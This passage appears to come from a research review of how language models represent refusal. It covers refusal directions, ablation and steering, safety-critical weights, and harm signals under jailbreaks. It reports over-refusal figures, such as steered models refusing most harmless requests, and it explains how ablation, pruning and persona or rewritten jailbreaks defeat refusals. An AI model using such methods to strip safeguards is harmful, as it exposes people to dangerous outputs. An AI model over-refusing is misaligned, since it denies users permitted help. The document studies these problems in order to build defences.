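The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features at each of three layers. For each kind of refusal, the team ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 features were shared by all 11 kinds. The most widely shared features seemed to respond to topics such as illicit content and disinformation, while more specialised ones responded to requests such as transcribing audio or picking stocks.

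The team's explanation is that each refusal direction combines a shared core, which determines whether the model refuses, with specialised features that influence how it refuses, so steering along any of the directions activates the core. To test this, they steered the models with the average of just the top ten features for each kind of refusal. They found much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, whereas random features had a much weaker effect.

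The size of the shared core is less certain. Ten of the 11 lists used the same pool of harmless prompts, so anything unusual about those prompts would affect all ten. A list of 1,000 features is also long when only a few are active at once, and many of the lower-ranked ones may have little to do with refusal. Some features were hard to interpret. One seemed to represent requests for harmful public messages in the combined data, but requests for unsupported media in another set.

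The paper's other evidence for a shared core is weaker than it first appears. In its main results, the paper reports that removing a direction based on all 11 kinds overturned 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. In its detailed results, the averages for that direction are only 35.0% to 45.8%, and the higher figures match those for directions that the team derived in other ways.

### Cones of refusal directions

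Arditi and colleagues had already found some evidence that one direction does not account for all refusal. After they ablated the direction, Llama-2 70B answered 62.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), but only 4.4% with it. The prompt apparently sustained refusal in some way that did not depend on that direction. The Qwen models showed no such difference, and the team found that the content of the system prompts did not fully explain why.

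Wollschläger and colleagues looked for other routes by searching for whole regions of activation space that control refusal. They describe these regions as cones. A cone contains every direction that we can make by adding together a few perpendicular basis directions in non-negative amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

In two dimensions, if b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although directions sampled from cones with more dimensions worked less reliably. Larger models generally supported cones with more dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, sampling from cones with more than four dimensions gave no further improvement.

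Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. When the team removed one direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker in later layers, because those layers mix information from different directions. They therefore set a stricter condition, that removing one direction must leave the strength of the other almost unchanged as activations pass through the network. Several directions met this condition and still controlled refusal much better than random ones. Removing more of them together had a larger effect, which suggests that they capture different parts of the mechanism.

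A gradient search can also find directions that control a model when someone edits its activations but play no part in its normal operation. To check for this, the team ran an automated attack that changed only the prompt's text. The attack suppressed one of the new directions and succeeded 36% of the time, so changing the prompt can at least affect that direction. The result doesn't show that common jailbreaks suppress it.

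A better direction may still help someone designing a patch a little. In Gemma 2 2B, the directions from the gradient search gave an equal or better trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones at every strength tested. This slightly qualifies Joad and colleagues' finding that the choice of direction makes almost no difference. They took all their directions from differences in means, so they did not test whether a search could improve the trade-off.

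### Steering towards refusal

If strengthening refusal were as easy as removing it, a developer could make a model safer just by strengthening the right feature. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They identified a refusal feature and held it at a fixed high value while the model ran. For comparison, they tested a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before responding.

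| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Multi-turn attack success | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Refusal feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Refusal feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model refuse many more harmful requests, but it also made the model less useful. At the higher setting, the model refused over two-thirds of the harmless requests and solved less than half as many mathematics problems as before. The system prompt stopped more of the multi-turn attacks than steering did at either setting, with almost no loss of capability.

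The steered model's accuracy fell in every broad subject area of MMLU, including mathematics, and it chose option C far too often. Over-refusal does not explain the lower scores, because the team found no refusals among the model's answers to the capability tests. The paper's abstract suggests that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general ability.

However, another experiment in the same paper suggests a different cause. When the team strengthened a feature that made the model talk about Western philosophy, accuracy could fall even more than when they strengthened refusal. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Philosophy has no special connection with safety, so much of the damage probably came from holding a feature at an unnaturally high value. This could also explain some of the capability that Llama-3.1-8B lost when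 Nguyen and colleagues steered it towards refusal.

Protective steering required a much smaller loss of capability against one type of attack, in which an algorithm optimises a string of text to add to the prompt. Holding two refusal features at the low value of 4 reduced the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2. But the team optimised the attack text against the unsteered model, so an attacker who could adapt to the steering might do better.

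The same low value did little against an attack in which another language model writes and revises the prompt. The attack's success rate fell only from 91.4% to 86.9%, although the team steered with just one feature in that test. They had to raise the value to 12 to bring the rate down to 10.0%, and that setting had badly damaged the model's other abilities.

Arditi and colleagues' analysis of an optimised string suggests a possible reason for the difference. In Qwen 1.8B, the string sharply weakened the refusal direction, and the attention heads that normally contribute most to that direction attended to the string instead of the harmful request. If other attacks of this type work the same way, modest steering could restore a signal that the model would have produced without the attack. A fluent prompt that disguises the request might prevent the signal from arising at all, so steering would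 have to supply all of it. This is only a hypothesis, since the analysis covered one string and one model.

### Removing mistaken refusals

Removing a direction can also make a model more useful without making it much less safe. Wang and colleagues looked for a false-refusal direction by contrasting ordinary harmless prompts with harmless prompts that models often refuse. Ablating this direction in Llama-2-7B greatly reduced over-refusal. However, it also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 2.3% to 46.1%, evidently because mistaken and justified refusals had a lot in common.

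The team therefore subtracted the overlap. Suppose the direction for justified refusals is (1, 0) and the one for mistaken refusals is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the second would also weaken the first, because the second has a component of 0.6 along the first. Subtracting that component leaves (0, 0.8), which is perpendicular to the direction for justified refusals. When the team ablated the corrected direction in Llama-2-7B, the model answered only 3.1% of the harmful requests, while its compliance with a difficult set of harmless requests rose from 14.8% to 65.6%.

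Across five models, compliance on that set rose by 13 to 51 points, and accuracy on two tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 1.1 points. Compliance improved less consistently on harmless prompts from other sources. On one such set, it rose by at most 6 points and fell slightly in two models. The edit also made some models slightly less safe. For example, Llama-3-8B answered 6.1% of one set of harmful requests, up from 3.1%.

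Wang and colleagues also compared adding and removing refusal directions in the same model, Llama-2-7B. Adding the direction for justified refusals made the model refuse more harmful requests, but lowered its scores on both tests and made it worse at predicting ordinary text. Removing the false-refusal direction hardly changed any of these. The comparison somewhat favours removal, because the team had discarded candidate directions whose removal changed the model's output too much. Still, it agrees with the results from Phi-3 Mini that pushing a model towards refusal harms its other abilities more than removing a carefully chosen direction does.

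### Steering only some prompts

A system can use a classifier to decide how to steer each request, instead of steering them all alike. Wang and colleagues compared their method with SCAN, an earlier system of this kind. Llama-2-7B answered 91.8% of harmless XSTest requests with SCAN and 85.2% with their method, but it also answered 6.5% of the harmful requests with SCAN and none with theirs. Its MMLU score with SCAN was 40.5%, almost 7 points lower than with their method. The SCAN figures come from the original SCAN paper, so differences in testing may account for part of these gaps.

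*AlphaSteer* (2025) makes the steering itself depend on the prompt. Instead of adding the same vector every time, it learns a matrix Δ that calculates a separate vector from each activation h:

h′ = h + strength × Δh

Training keeps Δh close to zero for ordinary prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. Suppose ordinary prompts have activations such as (2, 0) and (5, 0), while a plainly harmful prompt has the activation (3, 1). A matrix that maps each activation to its second number times r would add nothing to the ordinary activations and add r to the harmful one.

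This avoids the drawback of steering every prompt, but a weak harm signal causes the same problem as in the earlier toy example. A well-disguised jailbreak at (3, 0.1) would receive only a tenth of r. Increasing the strength until the model refused the jailbreak would push a harmless but alarming question at (4, 0.5) five times as hard as the jailbreak.

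## Is safety stored separately from general ability?

Ablating the refusal direction stops a model from refusing and hardly affects its performance in mathematics, so refusal looks separate from general ability. But that direction is in the model's activations, while most patches change its weights. Researchers who have looked for safety in the weights disagree about whether it is stored separately there.

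### Safety-critical weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter only for safety. They gave each weight (which they call a "neuron") one score for its importance to refusals and another for its importance to ordinary answers, then looked for weights that ranked high only on the first. They ran a similar search over ranks, the one-directional pieces that add up to a weight matrix.

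The safety-only part was small. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing under 3% of the weights made the model fail to refuse nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six knowledge and reasoning tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. That loss may be larger than it sounds, because guessing would average about 38% on these tests, which mostly offer two or four options. A fall to 50% would remove two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing. Removing ranks separated safety from ability more clearly. With about 2.5% of them removed, accuracy stayed at 58%, but the model failed to refuse 71% of plainly worded harmful requests.

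But accuracy fell to about 35% when the team removed the weights that scored highest for safety without first excluding those that also mattered for ordinary answers. Removing just the most safety-relevant rank out of 4,096 cut it to 38%. Both scores are close to chance, so the weights that matter most for refusal are also essential to almost everything else the model does.

Fine-tuning could also weaken refusal without changing the safety-only weights. With about two-thirds of the weights frozen, starting with the most safety-relevant, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions still left the model failing to refuse 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen.

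### Transplanting refusal

Removing weights shows which ones refusal needs. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested which weights are enough to produce refusal. They copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but no safety training. They did this with two pairs of models. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. The other was a safety-tuned Llama and Llama-3.1-8B. The test prompts were harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

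The table shows how many of these requests the hybrids refused after receiving either all the MLP weights or all the attention weights.

| Test | RealSafe pair: MLP | RealSafe pair: attention | Llama pair: MLP | Llama pair: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt (30 prompts) | 19 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| SGXSTest (30 prompts) | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| AdvBench (30 prompts) | 27 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| Larger set (100 prompts) | 61 | 8 | not tested | not tested |

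MLP weights transferred far more refusal in both pairs. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) offers a possible reason. MLP neurons cannot compare tokens, so they can only transform a safety signal that is already in the residual stream. If the untrained partner already had such a signal, new MLP weights might be enough to turn it into refusal.

However, the models have many more MLP weights than attention weights. Going by the models' dimensions, MLP weights make up about seven-eighths of the weights in the RealSafe model's layers and four-fifths in Llama's. The experiment had no control that copied equal numbers of weights. In the RealSafe pair, refusals on the larger set rose roughly with the amount copied: 8 for the attention weights, 24 and 44 for the two halves of the network, and 61 for the MLP weights. The position of the copied weights clearly mattered more in the Llama pair, where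 copying the first half of the network transferred 30 refusals across the three smaller tests and copying the second half transferred 2.

The study's most specific claim is about layers 8 to 11. The team divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and combined them one at a time, always adding the block that produced the most refusals. The block at layers 8 to 11 was chosen first in all six searches, across both pairs, but it never led by more than one refusal out of 30. On SGXSTest it tied with other blocks in both pairs, and the team broke the ties by counting other safe answers.

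The larger test also makes it hard to argue that refusal is stored in these layers specifically. On their own they produced 13 refusals out of 100, while the next-best block, layers 20 to 23, produced 11. The full set of MLP weights produced 61, so a seventh of the layers accounted for about a fifth of the effect. The half of the RealSafe network that contains layers 8 to 11 transferred fewer refusals than the other half. Some of the 13 refusals may also be noise. The team sampled answers with some randomness and reports only one run of the unmodified partner, which might have refused a few of the prompts on another run.

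The blocks also interacted. As the team added them one by one, refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 with the last block. These results are better evidence that safety is roughly concentrated in the MLP weights than that it is stored compactly in the middle of the network.

### The same direction in other architectures

The case for a compact representation is stronger in the activations. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested whether a refusal direction from a transformer also works in a state-space model, which has no attention and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token.

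The two models have different coordinates, so a direction from one can't be used in the other until the coordinates are aligned. The researchers ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a rotation that brought the first model's activations as close as possible to the second's. A quarter-turn, for example, sends the direction (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). A rotation cannot stretch or reshape a space, which matters because a more flexible map might have constructed the second model's refusal direction by itself.

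They then removed the mapped direction from the second model and measured how many harmful requests it answered. As a control, they removed a random direction that had gone through the same mapping.

| Second model | Source | No removal | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba (state-space) | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba (state-space) | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
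| RWKV-6 (recurrent) | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), state-space output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing the model's own direction raised the rate to 41.5%, and removing the mapped direction had about as much effect. The RWKV-6 result is weaker because removing a random direction also did a good deal of damage.

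A second set of controls tested the rotation itself. The researchers transferred a harm classifier from Llama to Falcon-Mamba and scored it by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. It scored 1.00, even on prompts matched for wording and length. When they fitted the rotation to activations from mismatched prompts, the score fell to 0.33, below the 0.5 expected by chance. On the hardest category of prompts, which they had held out, the transferred classifier scored 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own.

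In Falcon-Mamba, the effect of steering with a refusal direction depended heavily on where researchers measured that direction. A direction taken from what each layer adds to the residual stream reduced the success rate of one type of jailbreak to 6.0%, whether they applied it to the layer's output or to the stream. A direction measured in the stream itself left the rate at 100%, apparently because steering with it produced broken text that the judge counted as compliance. The apparent location of refusal can therefore depend on whether someone measures a layer's contribution or the running total in the stream.

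These are good reasons to think that different models represent harm in similar ways, but weaker evidence that the representation is separate from general ability. The rotation aligned the whole activation space, so it would probably carry over topic and tone as well. The paper describes capability as unchanged "by construction", because the detector that switches on its defence never fired on the capability tests. The defence is therefore well targeted, but the tests don't show what else depends on the direction.

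### The projection test

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* makes the main case that safety and general ability are entangled, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The team subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version to get the alignment update. They then found the directions that account for most of this update's size. If those directions hold safety, they should matter more for later training that affects safety than for other training.

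The test splits a later update into two parts. If the update is (3, 4) and the main alignment direction is (1, 0), keeping only the part along that direction gives (3, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 4). The test does this in every weight matrix, with many directions at once.

They made two later updates for each chat model, one from 20,000 mathematics problems and the other from 4,000 harmful questions and answers. They kept part of each update, added it back to the chat model, and measured either the model's accuracy on school mathematics or the harmfulness of its answers. GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. For comparison, they also kept the same number of randomly chosen directions, taken from the alignment update in one control and from a random matrix in the other.

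The table shows the results for keeping half of the directions. The random columns give both controls where they differ.

| Model | Maths: before, full update | Maths: main half | Maths: random half | Harm: before, full update | Harm: main half | Harm: random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13%, 36% | 25% | 22–23% | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34–3.37 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47%, 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74–1.78 |
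| Qwen2.5 3B | 61%, 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62–1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74%, 81% | 76% | 74–75% | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48–1.53 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20%, 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09–2.15 |

In every model, the main alignment directions accounted for more of the weight updates from both mathematics training and harmful training than random directions did. They also made the mathematics training more effective and the harmful training more harmful. The team concludes that these are directions of general learning, along which any change to the weights has a large effect.

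The two effects were not always equal, though. In Llama-2 7B, the main half accounted for about 52% of the full rise in harm, while random halves accounted for about 23%. For mathematics, the figures were 60% and 50%. In three of the other models, the main directions also had a larger advantage for harm than for mathematics. The directions may have had some special connection with safety beyond their general importance, but the comparison is rough because the mathematics gains are small and rounded.

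The team next tried the reverse. They trained the chat models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay along the main alignment directions. A separate store of safety should have let them filter out the harm and keep the mathematics. Instead, both fell together, and mathematics fell faster than it did when they removed random directions. (The detailed tables for this test are hard to use, since their captions and rising values fit the keeping test better.)

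A third test compared the main directions of the updates themselves. The largest overlap was between the harmful update and the mathematics update, although the harmful update might be expected to share directions with the alignment it undoes. The pattern held for a small Llama model trained with preference optimisation. Repeating the first two tests on ten single layers of a Qwen model revealed no layer that separated safety from learning.

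Models learn much more than safety from an alignment update, including how to follow instructions, so the team also trained Llama base models on safety data alone. This was a sensible control, but it did not make the models very safe. Llama-2 7B's harm score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat version scored 1.74. Because the models learned so little safety from this training, the resulting update is poor evidence of where safety is stored.

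### How overlapping weights can produce a clean direction

The results about weights conflict less than they seem to. Suppose chat training changes a layer's output by 10 units along a direction for answering in the right format, and by 1 unit along a perpendicular direction for refusal. The format direction accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the squared size of the change. A projection test on this main direction would detect only format, which helps a model learn to answer both mathematics questions and harmful ones. Ablating the refusal direction would stop refusal without changing the format.

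This also explains why Wei and colleagues could find a small part of the weights that mattered only for safety. They first excluded the parts that mattered for ordinary answers, while the projection test kept the largest changes regardless of what they did. When Wei and colleagues did not exclude those parts, they also found that safety and ability overlapped.

Newer methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning still start from different assumptions. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports that a few directions account for most of the safety signal in a LoRA patch's weights. Those directions could also matter for other tasks, so this finding does not establish that safety is stored separately. *LSSF* (2026) assumes a separation, in which the part of safety training that suppresses general ability has no effect on safety. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*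 (2025) accepts that meanings are entangled in ordinary activations and looks for safety in the features of a sparse autoencoder, where it reports that meanings are separate. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) changes how it represents the weights to create a clearer separation.

### The conflict over activations

The real disagreement between the two sides is about activations. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* concludes that models do not separate safe and unsafe activation patterns. For each model in a family, the team recorded the activations of three versions (the chat version and two fine-tuned ones) on 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. They then found the main directions of the activations for each set and measured how much these directions overlapped. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently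 overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics prompts.

Yet Bosco and Srinivasan's classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Both findings can be correct, because two sets of activations can share a main direction and still be separable. Suppose three harmful prompts have the activations (−10, 1), (0, 1) and (10, 1), and three harmless prompts have (−10, −1), (0, −1) and (10, −1). The main direction of both sets is (1, 0), so the overlap is complete, but a classifier can still separate them perfectly using the second number.

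The overlap measure is also too coarse to support the conclusion. Competition mathematics and toxic statements about minorities differ in topic, vocabulary and style as well as in harm. If the measure barely detects these differences, it would probably miss a harm signal too. The experiment is good evidence that harmful prompts do not occupy a large, separate region of activation space, but a model can represent harm without such a region.

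The narrower claim in the paper's appendix is easier to defend. It is that a direction can control refusal in a particular model, but that this does not establish a stable safety subspace that survives further training and affects nothing else. The transfer between architectures is some evidence that refusal directions are not quirks of one model. But Bosco and Srinivasan fitted a new rotation for each pair of finished models, so they did not test whether a direction stays the same when training continues.

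### What each side predicts for a patch

If safety is concentrated, a patch that changes only a small part of the weights should work about as well as one that changes them all and reduce capability less. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports this result in three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training all the weights on refusals made the models safer but worse at reasoning, and in the 14-billion-parameter model it changed most layers along the equivalent of roughly 40 to 100 directions. A rank-1 LoRA patch applied only to the MLP layers made the models about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level. Patching 16 middle layers was often enough, while patching early or late layers worked less well.

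The advantage did not extend to a model trained to follow instructions. In the researchers' simplified mathematical model, a patch with more rank than it needs does less damage to an ability that is spread over many dimensions. They assume reasoning is such an ability. If this holds, the damage from a patch depends on the ability at risk as well as on where safety is represented. The researchers tested only plainly worded harmful requests, and jailbreaks may need a larger change.

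If safety is entangled with general ability, training that avoids the directions that general ability uses should lose much of its effect on safety. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. At each step, they removed the part of the safety training update that overlapped with the changes that matter for small samples of general data. If the overlap were complete, no update would remain and the model would learn nothing from the safety training.

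The table compares this method with standard training on StrongReject, which measures safety on harmful requests, and IFEval, which measures instruction following. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model and training | StrongReject: before | Standard | Overlap removed | IFEval: before | Standard | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 56.6 | 97.3 | 94.8 | 67.3 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
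| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 56.6 | 97.7 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference | 44.8 | 63.6 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 63.4 |

The models kept at least 70% of the safety gain in every case. Under preference optimisation, Llama recovered most of its ability to follow instructions only by losing some safety, which fits partial entanglement. Qwen became safer under the same method. These results are hard to reconcile with complete entanglement, although removing the overlap protects only the abilities represented in the samples used. After supervised training, Qwen's score on a test of language understanding with deliberately altered text fell from 77.6 to 69.5, and removing the overlap raised it only to 69.7. Sun and colleagues describe overlap as one of several causes of capability loss, alongside the choice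 of data and training settings.

Over-refusal may be harder to separate from refusal than mathematical ability is. When Zong and colleagues copied all of RealSafe's MLP weights into its partner model, the hybrid refused 61 of the 100 harmful requests, but it also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests that RealSafe had wrongly refused and the partner had answered. Copying the attention weights transferred only 2 of these mistakes. Some separation was possible, since leaving out one MLP block raised justified refusals on TwinPrompt from 19 to 24 and lowered mistaken ones from 11 to 9.

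## Do models recognise harm that they fail to refuse?

A jailbreak changes the prompt but not the weights, so we can't find out why it works by examining the weights. Either the model fails to register that the request is harmful, or it registers the harm and answers anyway. The second case, disconnected safety, provides the best evidence for the claim that safety is represented in the wrong place. Zou and colleagues' probes detected harm in answers as the models wrote them. Other teams have since looked for signals of harm in the prompt, before the answer begins.

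### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, noticed that refusal often depends on the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last formatting token, in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. At both tokens, the model has already read the whole instruction.

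Refused harmful instructions and answered harmless ones form separate clusters at each position. These clusters could reflect either harm or refusal, because the two go together in both groups. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore examined the models' mistakes on plainly worded instructions. At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless ones that it refused lay closer to the harmless cluster. At the last formatting token, both kinds of mistake lay closer to the opposite cluster, so the activations there matched what the model did. The paper also checked neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

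Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions taken from these two positions in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A change of position can lower the similarity by itself, so the low figure may not be due only to the difference between harmfulness and refusal. In a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, *HARC* found a similarity of only 0.19 between harmfulness directions measured in the prompt and in the answer, although both are supposed to represent harm.

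### A steering test

Steering provides better evidence. Adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless instructions, so we cannot tell the directions apart by counting refusals. Zhao and colleagues instead placed each instruction inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that registers harm should then give the agreeable answer, "Certainly".

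| Instruction | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The table shows the typical pattern, in which the harmfulness direction behaved as a representation of harm should. Pushing the model along this direction causes a refusal in an ordinary conversation but produced "Certainly" here, so the push cannot simply be towards refusing.

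The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. The team concludes that this direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because the model still answered "No" for harmless instructions. But the direction also changed the answer for harmful instructions from "Certainly" to "No". A direction that just made "No" more likely would produce both results, whether or not the judgement changed. When a reader raised a similar point in the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team replied that the direction mainly elicits words of refusal, which vary with the context.

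Joad and colleagues' comparisons suggested that the standard refusal direction in Gemma is partly a signal of harm. If it were mostly a signal of harm in these models, adding it should have pushed the answers towards "Certainly", but it didn't.

### A detector built on the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies an instruction by the cluster its activation is closer to. They tested it on jailbreaks that had worked. On persuasion prompts against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. Persuasion was one of its strongest categories, but across all the types of jailbreak it was about as good as Llama Guard or better.

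The 75% is the most direct measure of disconnected safety in this work, because the model answered these requests while its activations were on the harmful side. In the other 25% of cases, the activations were not on the harmful side. The team reports that Latent Guard also did especially well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused.

Models may not have a single general signal for harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that rerouting Llama on one category of harm protected it best within that category.

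Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals without removing the information about harm that they should depend on. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions hardly affected its harm signal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that the refusal directions of Llama-3.1-8B weakened and moved during harmful fine-tuning as attack success rose.

### Which signal does a jailbreak lower?

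*HARC* extends this work from the prompt to the answer. It averages the activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer and defines two more directions, each scaled to length 1:

harm in the answer = (mean for harmful answers) − (mean for harmless answers)  
refusal in the answer = (mean for refusals) − (mean for harmful answers)

With the two prompt directions, this makes four directions. In layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, all four lie close to a single axis. By layer 27 of 32, the two harm directions still resemble each other, as do the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal have become nearly perpendicular, though the pair in the answer is only about 74 degrees apart (a similarity of 0.27). The separation looks this clean partly because the team chose to show the layer where it was clearest.

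Qwen2.5-7B does not have the same clear structure. At layer 27, the similarity between harm and refusal in the answer is 0.69, while the similarity between harm in the prompt and harm in the answer is 0.31. Similarity at that layer therefore depends more on position (prompt or answer) than on concept (harm or refusal). Across five model families, harm and refusal separated in the answer at the layers the method selected, but how well they separated in the prompt varied.

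The team then measured successful jailbreaks of three types along these directions. The table shows the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Type of prompt | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona the model should adopt | High | Low | High |
| Request rewritten by another model | Below harmless prompts | High | High |
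| Request disguised as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

Persona jailbreaks are the clearest case of disconnected safety, since the model detects the harm but the refusal signal does not follow. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also found that jailbreak prompts shift a model's activations away from the refusal direction.

Rewritten requests fit less easily with *HARC*'s repeated claim that successful jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal. The signal was high for these requests and the model still answered, so a high reading in a late layer is evidently not enough to produce a refusal. The harm signal was lower than for ordinary harmless prompts, which *HARC* suggests may be because rewriting makes a request look like educational material. In Qwen, persona prompts and rewritten requests both had moderate to high readings for harm and refusal, so it is less clear that either signal was suppressed.

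The model usually registers the harm again while it answers. The team argues that this happens too late, because the prompt has already committed the model to answering. However, the team measured each type of jailbreak at the token where its signal peaked, which shows that the signal appears at some point but not that it lasts. Jailbroken answers also score high on refusal, which is odd because the refusal direction was defined by subtracting harmful answers from refusals.

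### Training the two signals together

If the trouble is a missing link between harm and refusal, a patch could train the two signals to rise together. *HARC* does this with what it calls a coupling loss. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and p_refuse the equivalent for refusal at the formatting tokens. Then

loss on a harmful prompt = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_refuse)  
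loss on a harmless prompt = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refuse)

Suppose a harmful prompt has readings of 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal. The loss is 0 + 0.4, so training pushes only the refusal reading up. A harmless prompt with readings of 0.2 for harm and −0.1 for refusal has a loss of 0.2, so training pushes its harm reading down. The same loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer.

The formula adds the terms together, so it doesn't make refusal depend on harm. The loss trains both signals to be high on examples labelled harmful and low on the rest. A link can still form because both signals are trained on the same examples, and the two directions did become more similar in the trained layers.

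The patch also includes an ordinary loss that trains the model to write refusals, and a KL penalty for changing its output on harmless prompts:

total = coupling in the prompt + coupling in the answer + refusal text + 10 × KL

The team gave the KL penalty the largest weight because capability is the easiest thing to lose in fine-tuning. They trained LoRA adapters for 4,000 steps on harmful requests from Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker data and on ordinary conversations. They then tested the patch on four types of jailbreak: rewriting, persuasion, nested fiction and code. They count six baselines, but one is the unpatched model.

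The paper's main robustness measure, which it calls an attack success rate, is a judge's average score, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100. A score of 10 could therefore mean a few fully harmful answers or many slightly harmful ones. The table shows that score, the share of harmless XSTest requests refused, and the average of five capability tests.

| Patch | Llama-3.1-8B: harm score | XSTest refusals | Capability | Qwen2.5-7B: harm score | XSTest refusals | Capability |
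|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 10.9% | 66.8 | 63.2 | 9.1% | 71.4 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 15.7 | 23.9% | 64.7 | 25.7 | 33.9% | 63.0 |
| Preference optimisation | 6.7 | 48.8% | 64.5 | 32.4 | 16.5% | 70.3 |
| Rerouting | 12.0 | 11.3% | 66.6 | 50.9 | 5.7% | 70.1 |
| Representation bending | 7.8 | 87.8% | 55.1 | 1.9 | 100% | 46.2 |
| Conditional steering | 35.5 | 28.3% | 55.9 | 58.9 | 12.6% | 69.8 |
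| Coupling | 9.2 | 3.5% | 67.0 | 13.3 | 2.6% | 71.7 |

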